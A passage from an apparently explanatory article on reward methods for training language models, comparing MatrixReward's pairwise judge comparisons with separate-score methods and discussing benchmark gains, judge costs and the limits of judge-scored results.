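Comparing responses directly is another way to separate them. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a judge compare every pair among eight responses under each criterion, and gives more weight to criteria that separate the responses and don't duplicate others. A Qwen3-8B model trained this way averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks of open-ended tasks, compared with 57.9 for the same method with separate scores for each response and 56.1 for the best ordinary method with separate scores. Most of the gain therefore comes from the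 comparisons. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so a rubric with four criteria takes 112 requests to the judge per prompt. Asking about all the criteria in one request cuts this to 28 and lowers the average by only 0.8 points.

The same judge model supplied both the reward and the benchmark scores, so these results can't rule out the kind of inflation that Zhou measured. Weng and colleagues provide a partly independent check. Training with their combined reward raised four models' average scores over five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points. Two of those benchmarks test whether responses follow precise instructions, which programs can verify. On one of them, IFBench, Qwen3-4B improved from 29.4% to 35.9%. Its creative writing score rose more, from 59.4 to 79.8, but programs can't verify that gain.
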